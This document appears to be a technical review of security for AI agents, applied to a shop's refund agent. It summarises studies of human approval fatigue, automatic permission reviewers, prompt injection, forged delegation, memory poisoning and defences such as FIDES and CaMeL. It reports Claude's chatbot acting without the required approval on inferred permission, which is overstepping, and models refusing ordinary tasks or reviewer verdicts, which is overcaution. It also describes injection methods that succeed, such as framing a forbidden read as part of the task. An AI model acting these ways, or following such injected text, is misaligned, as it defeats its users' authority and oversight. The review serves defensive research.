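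Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing the prompts. Still, the setting alone doesn't easily explain why refusals fell during a session, since it stayed the same throughout.

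Developers' own accounts are more flattering but point the same way. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners who use agents. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% reported reading requests carefully, 33.6% skimming them and 20.6% approving by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests.

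*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar drift in a related task, reviewing code written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews asking for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. But reviews also took longer, so inattention may not fully explain the drift.

The study closest to the shop's situation is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Its 113 participants worked outside the software industry and supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The day's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for.

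One group had to approve or deny every action. They allowed 40% of the seven unrequested actions. One of these was a fairly innocent call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people approved. Without that call, they allowed 32%. They spent 142 seconds in total on the 18 decisions, about eight seconds each. At that speed, a clerk would need nearly two hours to handle the shop's 800 daily requests.

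Yan's participants were much better reviewers than Anthropic's testers. They stopped 60% of the unrequested actions and let through 94% of the required ones. The two tasks differ in many ways. Yan's had only 18 prompts, and each described the action in plain language, with the recipient or amount, so a person could judge one like "buy a $25 airport lounge pass" without technical knowledge.

Approval prompts from coding agents usually show a raw command. A command to run a setup script looks routine, but the person approving it can't see what the script does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

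So the 13.6% figure understates the case for approval, at least for decisions like refunds. A clerk can see that the photo shows a different lamp, or remember that the same customer complained last week, and the prompt may not include either fact. Approval also delays irreversible actions. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

The case against human approval is that these benefits depend on the reviewer's attention, which fades after a long series of harmless requests. A company may then record that a person approved each refund when the person only pressed a button. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* argues that this has already happened with coding agents. Such an approval step could be worse than none if the developer relied on it and left out the ownership check.

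### Asking less often

The simplest response is to ask for approval only on calls that need it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which code first blocks forbidden actions, then lets low-risk ones through, and sends only the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can reverse them. Microsoft's harness supports part of this through auto-approval rules. In one example, a finance assistant may place trades under $1,000 without asking. The shop could do the same for refunds under $20, though a rule that checks each call separately would also approve a hundred such refunds in a row.

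The harness also offers standing approvals, which let a user accept all later calls to a tool or only those with identical arguments. The broader option is dangerous for refunds, because a clerk who accepts one $15 refund and clicks "always approve" has also approved any later refund in the session, even one for $900.

Setting rules in advance may not help much. Another group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions as the actions came up. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were shown. Overall, this group's block rate for unrequested actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided on each action individually. Yan recruited some of its members later than the others, so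 the comparison isn't fully randomized, but the rules clearly didn't produce the expected improvement.

Another option is to ask for approval once, for a whole plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans give the reviewer more information than the single-line commands in most approval prompts. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read them. A plan is less useful to the shop, because the agent can't plan a refund until it has read the mail.

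### A model as the reviewer

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, replaces most approval prompts with a classifier that examines each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic made it the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with the paid testers, and its performance didn't decline as sessions grew longer.

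Anthropic also had outside firms attack it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes in response. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The reviewer accounts for little of that result, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average when Anthropic's latest models ran with permission checks turned off.

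In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reported a less favourable result in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 routine jobs, such as cancelling tasks and deleting old files. Each job had a defined set of permitted changes. They recorded what the agents tried to do and what the automatic reviewers decided.

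| Automatic reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorized actions blocked | Out-of-scope actions approved once the request stated the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 37% | 8% |
| Codex | 93% | 10% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 31% | 20% |

With the original requests, none of the reviewers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorized ones. Stronger models didn't fix this. Claude Opus 5.5 appeared to fix it in Claude Code, but only because it refused to give a verdict in the reviewer's second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block.

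These results are compatible with Anthropic's 89%, because the commands in Anthropic's experiment were recognizably dangerous, while those in the study by Yang and colleagues were mostly ordinary, such as deleting old files that belonged to a coworker. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the user's request nor any tool result contained the rule that made the action improper. A careful human without that rule would also have had to guess, although the owner of the files might have known it.

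Adding the rule to the request lowered both kinds of error. When the agents repeated the jobs with the limits stated from the start, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs, so the reviewers had none to catch. But the jobs contained no attacks, and an injected instruction might still cause an agent to ignore a stated limit.

Automatic review can also make it unclear who decided to allow an action. Michael and Roesner tested Claude's chatbot in mid-2026 with a tool set to "Needs approval" and found that the chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking. Its explanation, when they questioned it, was that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They could turn this behavior off only by blocking the tool.

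A refund to the wrong customer is more like the case of the colleague's files than like a dangerous command. It uses the same function and the same sort of arguments as a correct refund, so a reviewer without the ownership rule has little basis for spotting the error. The shop can state that rule exactly and enforce it in the refund function. It then needs a clerk or a reviewing model mainly for questions the code can't settle, such as whether the photo shows a cracked lamp base.

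## Whether permission checks hold across steps and between agents

The shop can put the ownership rule inside `issue_refund` and be fairly confident that no single refund breaks it. But a run consists of many calls, some of which are harmful only in combination. An agent allowed to look up orders and send email can send one customer's address to another with two permitted calls. Larger systems also divide the work among several agents, so the agent that pays a refund may see only another agent's summary of the customer's message.

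*Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) reports twelve experiments on weaknesses in permission checks across steps and between agents. The experiments covered LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their files, mail and chat accounts. All four used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini.

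### Identity, authorization and trust propagation

Lazer and colleagues distinguish between identity, authorization and trust propagation. Identity concerns who is requesting an action and whether that identity has been verified. Authorization determines which operations and resources the requester may use. Trust propagation concerns whether a component that receives a request or data from another component can still tell whose authority is behind it and where its content came from.

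Suppose the shop splits its agent in two. A mail agent reads messages and writes refund requests, and a refund agent holds the key to the card processor. A digital signature can prove the mail agent's identity as the sender of a request, but not its authorization to request a refund on order 4172 for this customer. Suppose a customer's email also claims that a manager has approved the refund, and the mail agent copies the claim into its request. The signature is genuine, but trust propagation has failed because the customer's claim looks like an internal decision. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, therefore keep separate records of who delegated authority to whom and of where each piece of content came from, since a check on a tool call needs both.

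The attacker in the experiments could send messages, plant text in documents, supply files, influence the agent's memory or pose as another agent, but had no administrator access or stolen passwords. An attack counted as successful only if its unauthorized effect occurred, for example if the agent read the private file or ran the command. Lazer and colleagues separately recorded cases where the model only proposed a command, so an attack counted as a failure may still have fooled the model completely.

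### Results of the twelve experiments

Two of the experiments tested prompt injection, one directly and one through a document. They gave identical results, so the table combines them. The memory figures are the share of responses that repeated a false claim.

| Attack | LangChain | LangGraph | AutoGen | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, three variants | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
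| Prompt injection, fourth variant | Forbidden tool called, secret not disclosed | Forbidden tool called, secret not disclosed | Failed | Forbidden tool called, secret not disclosed |
| Unauthorized chaining of permitted tools | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| File link changed after the check | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| File path leading outside the permitted folder | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
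| Shell command | Model complied, approval step stopped it | Model did not comply | Model did not comply | Model did not comply |
| Encoded instruction passed to a privileged component | Partly succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Remote-access command passed from planner to executor | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| False claims in session memory | 78.0% | 92.6% | 92.8% | 66.9% |
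| False claims in persistent memory | 47.6% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 45.1% |
| Forged delegation, without a check | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Forged delegation, with a check | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Forged reviewer identity, without a check | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Forged reviewer identity, with a check | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

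In the injection experiments, four agents each had to summarize a project report. They also had a tool for reading a secret file, which the task didn't require and their instructions told them not to use unnecessarily. Three variants of the attack tried to override the instructions, imitate the start of a new task, or claim special authority. The fourth presented the secret file as necessary for a complete summary, and three of the agents opened it.

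None of the three disclosed the secret in the final response, but an agent that can also send email has other ways to leak it.

The success of the fourth variant fits other evidence. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) compared crude injections with ones that present the same forbidden action as part of the user's task. GLM-4.7 attempted the action in 28.3% of trials with the crude injections and 100% with the second kind, while Mistral Large's rate rose from 2.7% to 45.9%. A test set of mainly crude attacks would therefore make an agent look much safer than it is.

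### Permitted tools and outdated checks

In the tool-chaining experiment, each agent had tools for reading, encoding and writing files but was authorized only to summarize a report. The attack was meant to copy a secret into an output file. All four agents read the secret, but they differed in how much of the rest of the attack they completed.

Lazer and colleagues count the unauthorized read as the main violation. A check on which file the first call could open would have stopped the attack, so the result shows a little less about chaining than the term suggests. The shop's leak of a customer's address is harder to catch because looking up an order and sending a reply are both legitimate. To catch it, a check on either call needs information about what the other one did. *ChainCaps* (2026) proposes attaching permissions to the data, so that a value can lose permissions as it moves between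 tools but can't regain them.

In the outdated-check experiment, the agent opened a report through a link inside its permitted folder. The code confirmed that the link led to a harmless file, but the attacker redirected the link before the agent read the report. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. All three versions of the experiment relied on the outdated check. The LangChain version stored the approved path with the tool, the LangGraph version stored it in the workflow's state, and in the AutoGen version a validating agent passed it to a reading agent.

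Agents lengthen the gap between a check and the action, because a model call or an hour's wait for a clerk may come in between. If a colleague pays a refund by phone during that wait and the clerk then approves it, the customer gets the money twice unless `issue_refund` checks again at the moment of payment. Permissions can also change while an agent is working. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that when someone revokes a permission during a long task, the change has to interrupt the agents already working on it.

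The path experiment tested the same kind of boundary without the change in timing. A list of attachments included one entry that pointed outside the permitted folder. The code for LangChain, LangGraph and AutoGen resolved each path to its actual location and rejected the one outside the folder, while OpenClaw relied on its sandbox. All four still processed the legitimate attachments.

### The shell-command experiment

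In the most instructive experiment, the agent's task was to inspect a directory and summarize its contents, and the attack tried to make it run commands that would delete the directory. Every attack failed. Under LangChain, the model followed the malicious instruction and requested the commands, but an approval step paused the run before they reached the operating system. Under the other three frameworks, the model didn't comply.

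The LangChain result is evidence that the approval step works after an attack has fooled the model. The other three results show only that the model resisted this attack, so the controls around the shell tool had nothing to stop. The experiment therefore tested only LangChain's protection, although LangChain would rank last on the model's behaviour alone.

It is also odd that one model gave different responses to the same attack. Differences between the implementations, such as the prompts, the tool interface or the order of steps, could be the cause. It could also be chance, since a model's output varies between runs and the paper reports one outcome per framework here rather than a success rate.

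Such differences can be accidental. LangChain has the table's best result for encoded instructions only because the model made a decoding error and the agent created the file under the wrong name.

The approval step only paused the run. In real use, a person would still have to refuse approval, and Anthropic's paid testers seldom did. The LangChain experiment tested the mechanism without a human reviewer, though its result still has some value.

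### Requests that pass from one agent to another

Dividing an agent so that the part reading untrusted text has no dangerous tools, as developers sometimes do, isn't enough to contain prompt injection. In one experiment, a decoder with no file access automatically passed its output to an executor that could create files, and the executor followed the instruction hidden in the text. In another, a planner that could only read maintenance requests wrote instructions for an executor with a simulated shell. A command to open remote access for an outsider reached the executor under all four frameworks, and a detector for that kind of command blocked it there.

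Dividing the work moved the dangerous call to another component, but nothing checked whether the original requester was allowed to make it. The detector was useful, but it recognizes only one type of command and would not flag an improper refund.

Lazer and colleagues then ran two attacks with and without an authorization check. The first hid a request in a project summary, along with a claim of administrative authority. One agent turned this into a structured handoff for a second agent, which could read protected files. Without a check, the second agent read the secret and disclosed it in its report under every framework. The protected version, which leaked no secrets, first checked whether the originating agent had the right to delegate. If it did not, the code removed the requested action and file path from the handoff, and the second agent either lost the file tool or was replaced by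 one that never had it.

In the other attack, an outsider posed as a trusted reviewer and claimed to have approved creating a file. Without a check, all four agents accepted the claim and created the file. In the protected version, a separate reviewing step recorded the approved action, the filename and the request number. A coordinator compared this record with the request before anything ran. The check stopped the forgery in every framework, and legitimate requests from the reviewer still worked in the control runs.

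The paired tests are the clearest part of the study because the researchers ran each attack on the same system with and without a check. The results are somewhat predictable, since they left the check out of one version, and its failure is weak evidence of how a careful developer would use LangGraph. The tests do show that developers can add the check to four quite different designs. The researchers used middleware in LangChain, fixed routing in LangGraph, a supervising agent in AutoGen, and runtime restrictions in OpenClaw.

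Other evidence suggests that developers have to add permission checks themselves. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) found no built-in limits on delegated authority in the default configurations of LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. The LangGraph test used a scripted agent instead of a model, so that result doesn't depend on whether a model falls for an attack. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells a product to fill this gap, but Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, also found that LangChain and LangGraph don't check the values in a model's tool calls against a policy by default.

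Checking only the sender is not enough when a request passes through several agents. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) describes a simulated medical reimbursement process in which a client's request passes through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent. Each agent signs its own request, and separate evidence of the original authorization is passed along the chain. The system rejected 14 of 15 attacks. In the other, a test of a single component, the component accepted a delegation that gave the hospital's agent an extra permission. The code checked that the right participants appeared in the right order, but it didn't check that permissions never expanded along the chain.

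In a second experiment, a dishonest hospital agent held the key shared by everyone who creates or checks the evidence. The agent raised the maximum payment from €120 to €9,000 and produced new evidence that passed every check. The signature correctly identified the agent, but it couldn't show that the original authorization had been for €9,000. Donno and colleagues conclude that each recipient must be able to verify the authorization back to its origin. The shop doesn't need such evidence for the amount, because `issue_refund` already checks it against the order database.

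### False information in memory

Many agents save notes for later sessions, and an attacker who gets a false note saved may not need to contact the agent again. Lazer and colleagues treat this separately from access control, because the agent may have permission to read the note and the problem is that the note is false.

The session experiment inserted false claims into the conversation history, for example as a recap or a handoff note, and then asked questions in twelve subject areas. The agents repeated the claims in 66.9% to 92.8% of responses, and never did so when nothing was injected. The claims persisted over three questions in a row. LangGraph and AutoGen had the model verify or criticize its first answer in a second step, yet they repeated the claims more often than LangChain, which had no such step. OpenClaw had the lowest rate, but it answered only 61.3% of ordinary questions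 correctly, compared with about 90% for the others.

The experiment on persistent memory is weaker evidence. The agents retrieved a poisoned record for 82.3% of the relevant questions and repeated the false claim in 45.1% to 49.3% of responses. But 72 of the 156 records were poisoned, a far higher share than most attackers could expect to achieve, and accuracy on clean questions was only 24.1% to 33.3%. All four frameworks also used the same retrieval system. The differences between frameworks are smaller than AutoGen's variation between runs, so they aren't a reason to choose one framework over another.

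*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and measured what the agent did rather than what it repeated. The study planted one malicious instruction in a tool result and followed the agent through later tasks with five different memory systems. The memory systems returned all or part of the instruction in 33% to 90% of those tasks, but the agent carried it out in only 8% to 21%. When the attack was tuned to each memory system, the agent carried it out in 9% to 46%. In a harder test, with several kinds of task and about 50 ordinary conversations already in memory, the agent carried out even the tuned instructions in at most 5.3% of later tasks. Retrieving an instruction and carrying it out are therefore separate steps, as in the Lazer study, and a crowded memory offers some protection.

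That protection is weaker when the later task is closely related to the planted note. In such cases, *Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that agents acted on a retrieved note 60% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 89% with Gemini 3.1. A false note about the shop's refund policy would be closely related to nearly all of its agent's tasks.

A model may recognize the attack and still leave a malicious note in memory. In *Bad Memory* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused to follow one planted rule but left it for the user to delete, so the rule remained for later sessions. Across its tests with several attacks, malicious entries persisted in 93.3% of trials with Opus 4.7 and 40.0% with GPT-5.5. How the agent handles memory also matters. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that Hermes was much easier to poison than OpenClaw. Hermes saves notes freely and loads them into its system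 prompt at the start of each session.

Memory can also cause an ordinary authorization failure when several people use the same agent. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw and three similar agents, mostly with default settings. In all four, one user could obtain a secret that another user had told the agent. A shop that kept one memory for all its customers would risk the same thing. It could prevent this by having its code load only the authenticated customer's notes.

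### Whether the results apply to newer models

gpt-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a poor stand-in for the best current models. Mellafe Zuvic found that it attempted the forbidden action in every trial of the task-related attack, while fifteen flagship models did so in 18.9% of trials on average. The Lazer study therefore probably exaggerates how easily an attack would succeed against a flagship model. But companies do use small models for high-volume work such as customer mail, and the twelve cheaper models in the same comparison attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average.

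Lazer and colleagues acknowledge that other models and production systems may behave differently. They also warn that their results describe the configurations they built, including checks they wrote themselves, and not guarantees that the frameworks provide. Using one model everywhere makes the comparison tidier, but separating the model's effect on an outcome from the framework's would require running several models on each framework.

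In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested attacks in July across 18 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and 12 configurations. Eleven configurations used a framework, and one called the model directly. The attacks hid instructions mostly in the descriptions of outside tools, which reach the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tool servers. An attack counted as successful if the agent sent a call that served the attacker, even if no secret got out. Confirmed theft of a secret made up 12.1% of the successes.

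Averaged over all models, the attacks succeeded 24.2% of the time on LangChain, 23.7% on Semantic Kernel and 25.3% with no framework. The averages for individual models ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. No framework deliberately checked the tool descriptions. Attacks on AG2, a community offshoot of AutoGen, succeeded only 4.6% of the time because its code rarely completed the outgoing call, so Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating it as a secure choice.

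This agrees with the Lazer study on the main point, that the frameworks add little protection until a developer configures it. The choice of framework still matters, however. For a given model, success rates typically differed by about 10 percentage points across the nine configurations with similar averages, and by 36.5 points for Llama 4 Maverick. Such differences could explain why gpt-4o-mini followed the shell instruction only under LangChain. The study also doesn't cover long chains of delegation, because each test used a single user request.

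Two smaller comparisons found a similar pattern. In a set of legal tasks in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), indirect attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 66.2% of the time on OpenAI's Agents SDK and 65.0% on OpenClaw. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 9.5% on Anthropic's own framework and 12.5% on OpenClaw. In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) kept OpenClaw fixed and changed the model, and OpenClaw resisted between 17% and 83% of attacks. With an added approval layer, the range was 19% to 92%, so the layer did not make up for a weak model.

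A better model would probably improve many of the Lazer results, including those for prompt injection and the shell command. It would not prevent the attack that changed the file link, because that attack did not involve deceiving the model. The agent was doing its assigned task, and the code relied on an outdated check.

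## Labels that track untrusted data through an agent

Information-flow control records where data came from and who may read it, so that a check can stop a leak through several permitted calls, such as the shop agent sending one customer's address to another customer. Each piece of content carries a label with this information, and code works out the label of anything the agent derives from that content. Before a sensitive tool runs, the code compares the labels with a policy. It applies the same rule to all text from untrusted sources, so it doesn't have to guess whether a text is an attack, as a detector does.

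### How labels combine

The idea is about fifty years old. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, worked it out for agents. A label has two parts. The integrity part is T for trusted or U for untrusted. The confidentiality part can simply be "public" or "secret", but a set of permitted readers, R, is more useful to the shop. If one piece of content has the label (i₁, R₁) and another has (i₂, R₂), anything derived from both gets the label

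(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

where T ⊔ T = T and every other combination gives U. So the result is untrusted if any ingredient is, and only people who may read all the ingredients may read the result. Nobody can trace exactly which parts of a prompt shaped a model's output, so the output gets the combined label of the whole prompt.

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the request and its arguments are trusted. The second allows a message to be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read its content. Suppose the shop applies the first policy to `issue_refund` and the second to `send_reply`. Alice then writes in, quotes Ben's order number and asks for a refund.

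| Step | Label of the new content | Label of the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The run starts with the system prompt and the server's request | (T, everyone) | (T, everyone) |
| `read_mail` returns Alice's message | (U, {Alice, staff}) | (U, {Alice, staff}) |
| `look_up_order` returns Ben's order | (T, {Ben, staff}) | (U, {staff}) |

Both policies apply no matter how persuasive Alice's message was. If the model now requests the refund, the first policy blocks it because the prompt is untrusted. If the model tries to email Alice, the second policy blocks the email because she is no longer a permitted reader, so she doesn't receive Ben's address.

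Now suppose Alice writes about her own cracked lamp. Her order has the readers {Alice, staff}, so the agent may reply to her. But the prompt is still untrusted, so the policy still blocks the refund. In this simple form, the system blocks every refund that a customer asks for, whether or not it is fraudulent.

### How FIDES hides untrusted text

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built the FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System) agent design to reduce this problem. When a tool returns content with a more restrictive label than the prompt's, FIDES stores the content in a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. An agent can therefore forward three emails to a colleague while its prompt stays trusted.

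When a task requires a model to read the text, the main model can send the variable and a question to a quarantined model, which has no tools. Willison proposed this division in 2023 as the "Dual LLM pattern". An injection may still manipulate the quarantined model's output, but that model can only return a value, which FIDES stores in another untrusted variable. The main model can also read a variable directly, but its prompt then becomes untrusted.

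The design also allows a policy to accept very short answers where it would reject free text. A yes or no carries a single bit, which is too little for an instruction. With this exception, the shop could pay refunds again. The quarantined model would answer whether the mail reports a broken item, the main model would read "yes" and request the refund, and the shop's code would supply the order number. Alice could still lie about her lamp, or use an injection to turn a "no" into a "yes", but she couldn't redirect the refund to Ben's order.

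Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The attack counts below exclude cases they judged the benchmark had scored wrongly. The other columns show the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
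| Basic agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look because the researchers used the benchmark's own attacks to choose the labels. AgentDojo has no labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of its attacks used that field. Developers of a real system have no list of future attacks to work from. The test shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't measure how often developers get them right.

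Averaged over the four environments, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks, while FIDES with policy checks completed only 50%. The basic agent with the same checks completed 42%, so hiding text in variables recovered some of the loss. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. The tested version of FIDES left out the exception for short answers, which the researchers considered unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks.

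Some of the failures were intentional. In many of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy forbids. Outside data determines the right action in 5% of the workspace tasks, 10% of the travel tasks, and about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks. Nearly all of the shop agent's work is of this kind, because the agent can't decide on a refund without reading the mail.

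### Counting approvals instead of lost tasks

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, February 2026), by largely the same team, responds to the objection about lost tasks. The researchers consider the usual comparison unfair because it credits the unprotected agent with every payment and message it sends, although many real products ask a person before such actions. They think it is fairer to compare how many approvals each agent needs.

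They also built PRUDENTIA, an extension of FIDES that tells the main model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. PRUDENTIA can ask a person to endorse a piece of text, which changes its label to trusted. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. These are the AgentDojo results with GPT-5:

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed for the completed tasks |
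|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent that asks before every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic agent with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

PRUDENTIA's advantage depends on the model. With GPT-4o, it completed 42.5% of tasks without approvals, compared with 50.3% for FIDES. It also uses more tokens. A banking task with GPT-4o cost about 0.4 cents for the basic agent with labels, 1.5 cents for FIDES and 3.9 cents for PRUDENTIA, though the researchers had not tried to reduce the cost. At 3.9 cents each, the shop's 200 daily messages would cost less than $8 a day.

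The argument about approvals is reasonable, but Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that a person would stop any harmful call. Yet most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command. People would probably pay more attention to seven requests than to fifty, but an endorsement is a bigger decision than an approval. If a clerk endorses an email with a hidden instruction, that instruction is treated as trusted for the rest of the run.

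### What developers have to label in Agent Framework

Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework in May 2026 as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes two main pieces of middleware. One combines labels as content moves through the agent, and the other checks the policy before each tool call. The framework blocks any call that breaks the policy or, if the developer prefers, asks a person to approve it. By default, the framework also hides untrusted tool results in variables and has a quarantined model process them.

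The developer still has to label the data sources and set the policy for each tool. For the shop, `read_mail` has to mark the messages it returns as untrusted. `issue_refund` needs a setting that blocks untrusted input, and `send_reply` needs a limit on how confidential the data it sends can be.

That limit would be awkward to choose. Microsoft's version has three levels of confidentiality, "public", "private" and "user identity", instead of sets of readers. If the limit is "public", the agent can't send Alice her own order details. If it is "private", the label alone doesn't stop the agent from sending her Ben's details. The shop would have to write its own check that the recipient owns the order.

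Forgetting a label is more dangerous, because the framework treats results from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If the shop later adds an unlabelled tool that reads product reviews, a stranger's review enters the prompt as trusted text, and an instruction in it could trigger a refund that the policy was supposed to block. Microsoft acknowledges this limitation and has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted. As with tool permissions, the stricter default would make an oversight easier to catch.

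### CaMeL: planning before reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), separates planning from reading more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) explains the design. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes the entire plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model without tools extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, records the sources and permitted readers of every value, and checks a policy at each tool call.

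CaMeL's planning model writes the program before any tool has returned a result. For the shop, the program might read the mail, use the quarantined model to determine whether the item is broken, and issue a refund if it is. The mail can affect which branch the program takes, but it can't add a step. FIDES is more flexible because its main model chooses one step at a time and can open a variable if it has to.

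Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, called the CaMeL paper the first real break from two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". He isn't a neutral judge, because CaMeL builds on a pattern he proposed. Kolluri and colleagues report that CaMeL and the original FIDES reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026) that CaMeL's protection can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. One agent may insert text from a tool result into its request to another agent. The second agent's planning model then reads that text as part of its user's instructions. The shop would face this failure if its mail agent copied a customer's claim into a request to the refund agent.

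Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends another into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model never reads the variables' contents. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo split among several agents, with 949 attacks per model and setup. The three figures in each cell are for no CaMeL, separate CaMeL agents and multi-CaMeL.

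| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 86.6% / 73.2% / 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 69.1% / 53.6% / 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% / 0.5% / 0.0% | 78.4% / 38.1% / 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% / 0.4% / 0.0% | 76.3% / 42.3% / 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 27.8% / 13.4% / 7.2% |

Claude Fable 5's completion rates are low partly because it often refused tasks that contained no attack. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%. Most failures under CaMeL happened because the plan was final before the agent had read any data, so the program could not add a step when a tool result showed that one was needed.

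Multi-CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's task completion rate by about 21 points and prevented no attacks, since none had succeeded without it. The benchmark uses fixed attacks, so this result doesn't show that the protection is useless. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model. Their own test ran CaMeL without any data policies, so it measured protection against added steps but not against leaks through permitted ones.

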